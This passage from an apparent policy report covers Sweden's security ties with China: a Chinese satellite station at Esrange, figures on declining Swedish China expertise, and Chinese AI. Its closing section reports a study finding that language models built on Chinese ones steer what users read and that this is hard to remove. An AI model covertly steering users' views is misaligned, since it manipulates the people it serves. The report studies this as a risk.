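The Chinese Academy of Sciences built and runs China's first fully owned satellite ground station abroad, according to Chen in *China launches its first fully owned overseas satellite*. The station is at Esrange, a space centre belonging to the Swedish Space Corporation (SSC). It is so far north that it can contact satellites in polar orbits often, and the academy said it would get data more than twice as fast as before.

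SSC answered that its customer was a civilian institute that used the images for purposes such as environmental monitoring and planning, and that China could easily buy better images on the open market. In a statement of 16 January 2019, SSC (2019) said that it could control how customers used its ground stations and that it consulted expert agencies about the risks. It also noted that American and European agencies received weather data from Chinese satellites it served at Esrange.

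The point about commercial images deals with only part of the problem, because an armed force may value getting its own images quickly and might be unable to buy them from foreign companies in a war. Swedish media also reported that SSC's chairman had signed an agreement on the station in 2008 with Lieutenant General Zhang Jianqi, who ran China's satellite launches, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese embassy in Sweden hits out at ‘totally irresponsible’ security threat claims*. The general's signature makes it harder to regard the project as purely civilian, but it does not show what the station was used for after it opened in 2016.

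In September 2020 SSC told Reuters that it would not renew contracts giving China access to its antennas in Sweden, Chile and Australia. A spokeswoman said geopolitical changes had made the Chinese market harder to assess, according to Business Recorder. This was a clear change from SSC's confidence 20 months earlier. The announcement alone does not show what happened to the Kiruna station, because the contracts covered SSC's antennas and the station was Chinese-owned.

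### The shortage of China expertise

At the end of his essay, Hellström noted that two decades after the 1999 strategy had called for more knowledge of Asia, the government still had too few officials who knew China well, and the number of university students learning Mandarin had not clearly increased. He welcomed the planned national knowledge centre, which was to have up to nine staff and cover subjects including technology, innovation and company acquisitions. He thought the centre would also need to exchange information with foreign counterparts, and that Swedish agencies, companies and civil society would have to coordinate better.

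That centre has since measured the problem. Mackerle and Jerdén (2026), in *Tillbakagången för svenskt Kinakunnande och hur vi kan vända utvecklingen* ("The decline of Swedish China expertise and how we can reverse it"), tracked the supply of people with knowledge of China since 2012. In that year the government had decided to expand Chinese teaching in schools, partly to help Swedish companies compete. The results were poor:

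| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pupils leaving upper secondary school with a grade in Chinese | 877 (2014/15) | 264 (2024/25) |
| Beginners in Chinese at university, full-time equivalent | 1,138 (2012) | 960 (2025) |
| Swedes living long-term in China | about 3,000 (before the pandemic) | 2,000–2,500 (2025) |
| Students on undergraduate courses about China, full-time equivalent | 170 (2019) | 318 (2025) |

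The university figures support Hellström's assessment and suggest that it was too mild. The number of students beginning Chinese had fallen steeply by 2016–2017 and had not recovered when he wrote. It was still 783 in 2024, and the later rise owes much to distance courses at Dalarna University, where about a fifth of the students live abroad. Most beginners study Chinese for no more than one term. Only 12 people received Swedish student aid to study Chinese in China in 2024/25, less than a twentieth of the number in 2012/13.

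The decline in research was less consistent. Swedish universities produced 83 doctoral theses on China in the social sciences and humanities between 2012 and 2025, and the total for 2021–2025 was a little over two-thirds of that for 2012–2016. Research grants varied too much from year to year to show a clear trend. The definition of a China project was also broad. Two of the three largest grants went to a group developing AI methods for measuring poverty in Africa, which studied Chinese development programmes as one part of its research.

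Sweden still ranks near the top in Europe for the number of China experts at research organisations close to policymaking. But many of them trained in the 2000s or earlier, so Sweden could face a shortage later. Mackerle and Jerdén did not count China experts inside government, though they report that several agencies have increased their monitoring of China. Their figures therefore support Hellström's claim about students more directly than his claim about officials.

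Swedes' worsening views of China cannot fully explain the decline, because the biggest fall in university beginners came before those views worsened most. Mackerle and Jerdén also mention the closure of Sweden's Confucius Institutes, the pandemic, and Swedish companies' growing preference for hiring locally in China. They partly blame the lack of an institution responsible for the long-term supply of expertise. Their proposals include language scholarships, dedicated university posts and teaching Chinese at the armed forces' interpreter school.

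### Artificial intelligence

The 2019 communication listed risks of working with China on innovation: industrial espionage, weak protection of intellectual property and privacy, state control of the internet, and military-civil fusion. Hellström repeated the list in his essay. All of these risks can arise in AI research, but he did not make that connection, and he has no known statements on military AI, AI surveillance or AI governance.

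Others in Sweden have covered the subject. *China's AI Ecosystem*, a 2022 Stockholm School of Economics report by Anders C. Johansson, surveyed Chinese policy, companies, research and talent and drew lessons for Swedish organisations working on AI. In 2026 the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency published a study of Chinese AI and propaganda that it had paid for. The authors, from the China Media Project, are responsible for its conclusions.

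In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested language models from ten companies, including models built on Chinese ones. None was completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls public opinion guidance, which includes steering what people read as well as blocking it. Developers who adapted Chinese models struggled to remove this guidance. The study is qualitative, so it is stronger evidence that the problem is widespread among the tested models than of how often users encounter it or change their minds because of it.

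Such models could be harder to deal with than Huawei's equipment. PTS could name two suppliers and order operators to remove their products, but the licences of many open Chinese models let a company build on them without disclosing it.
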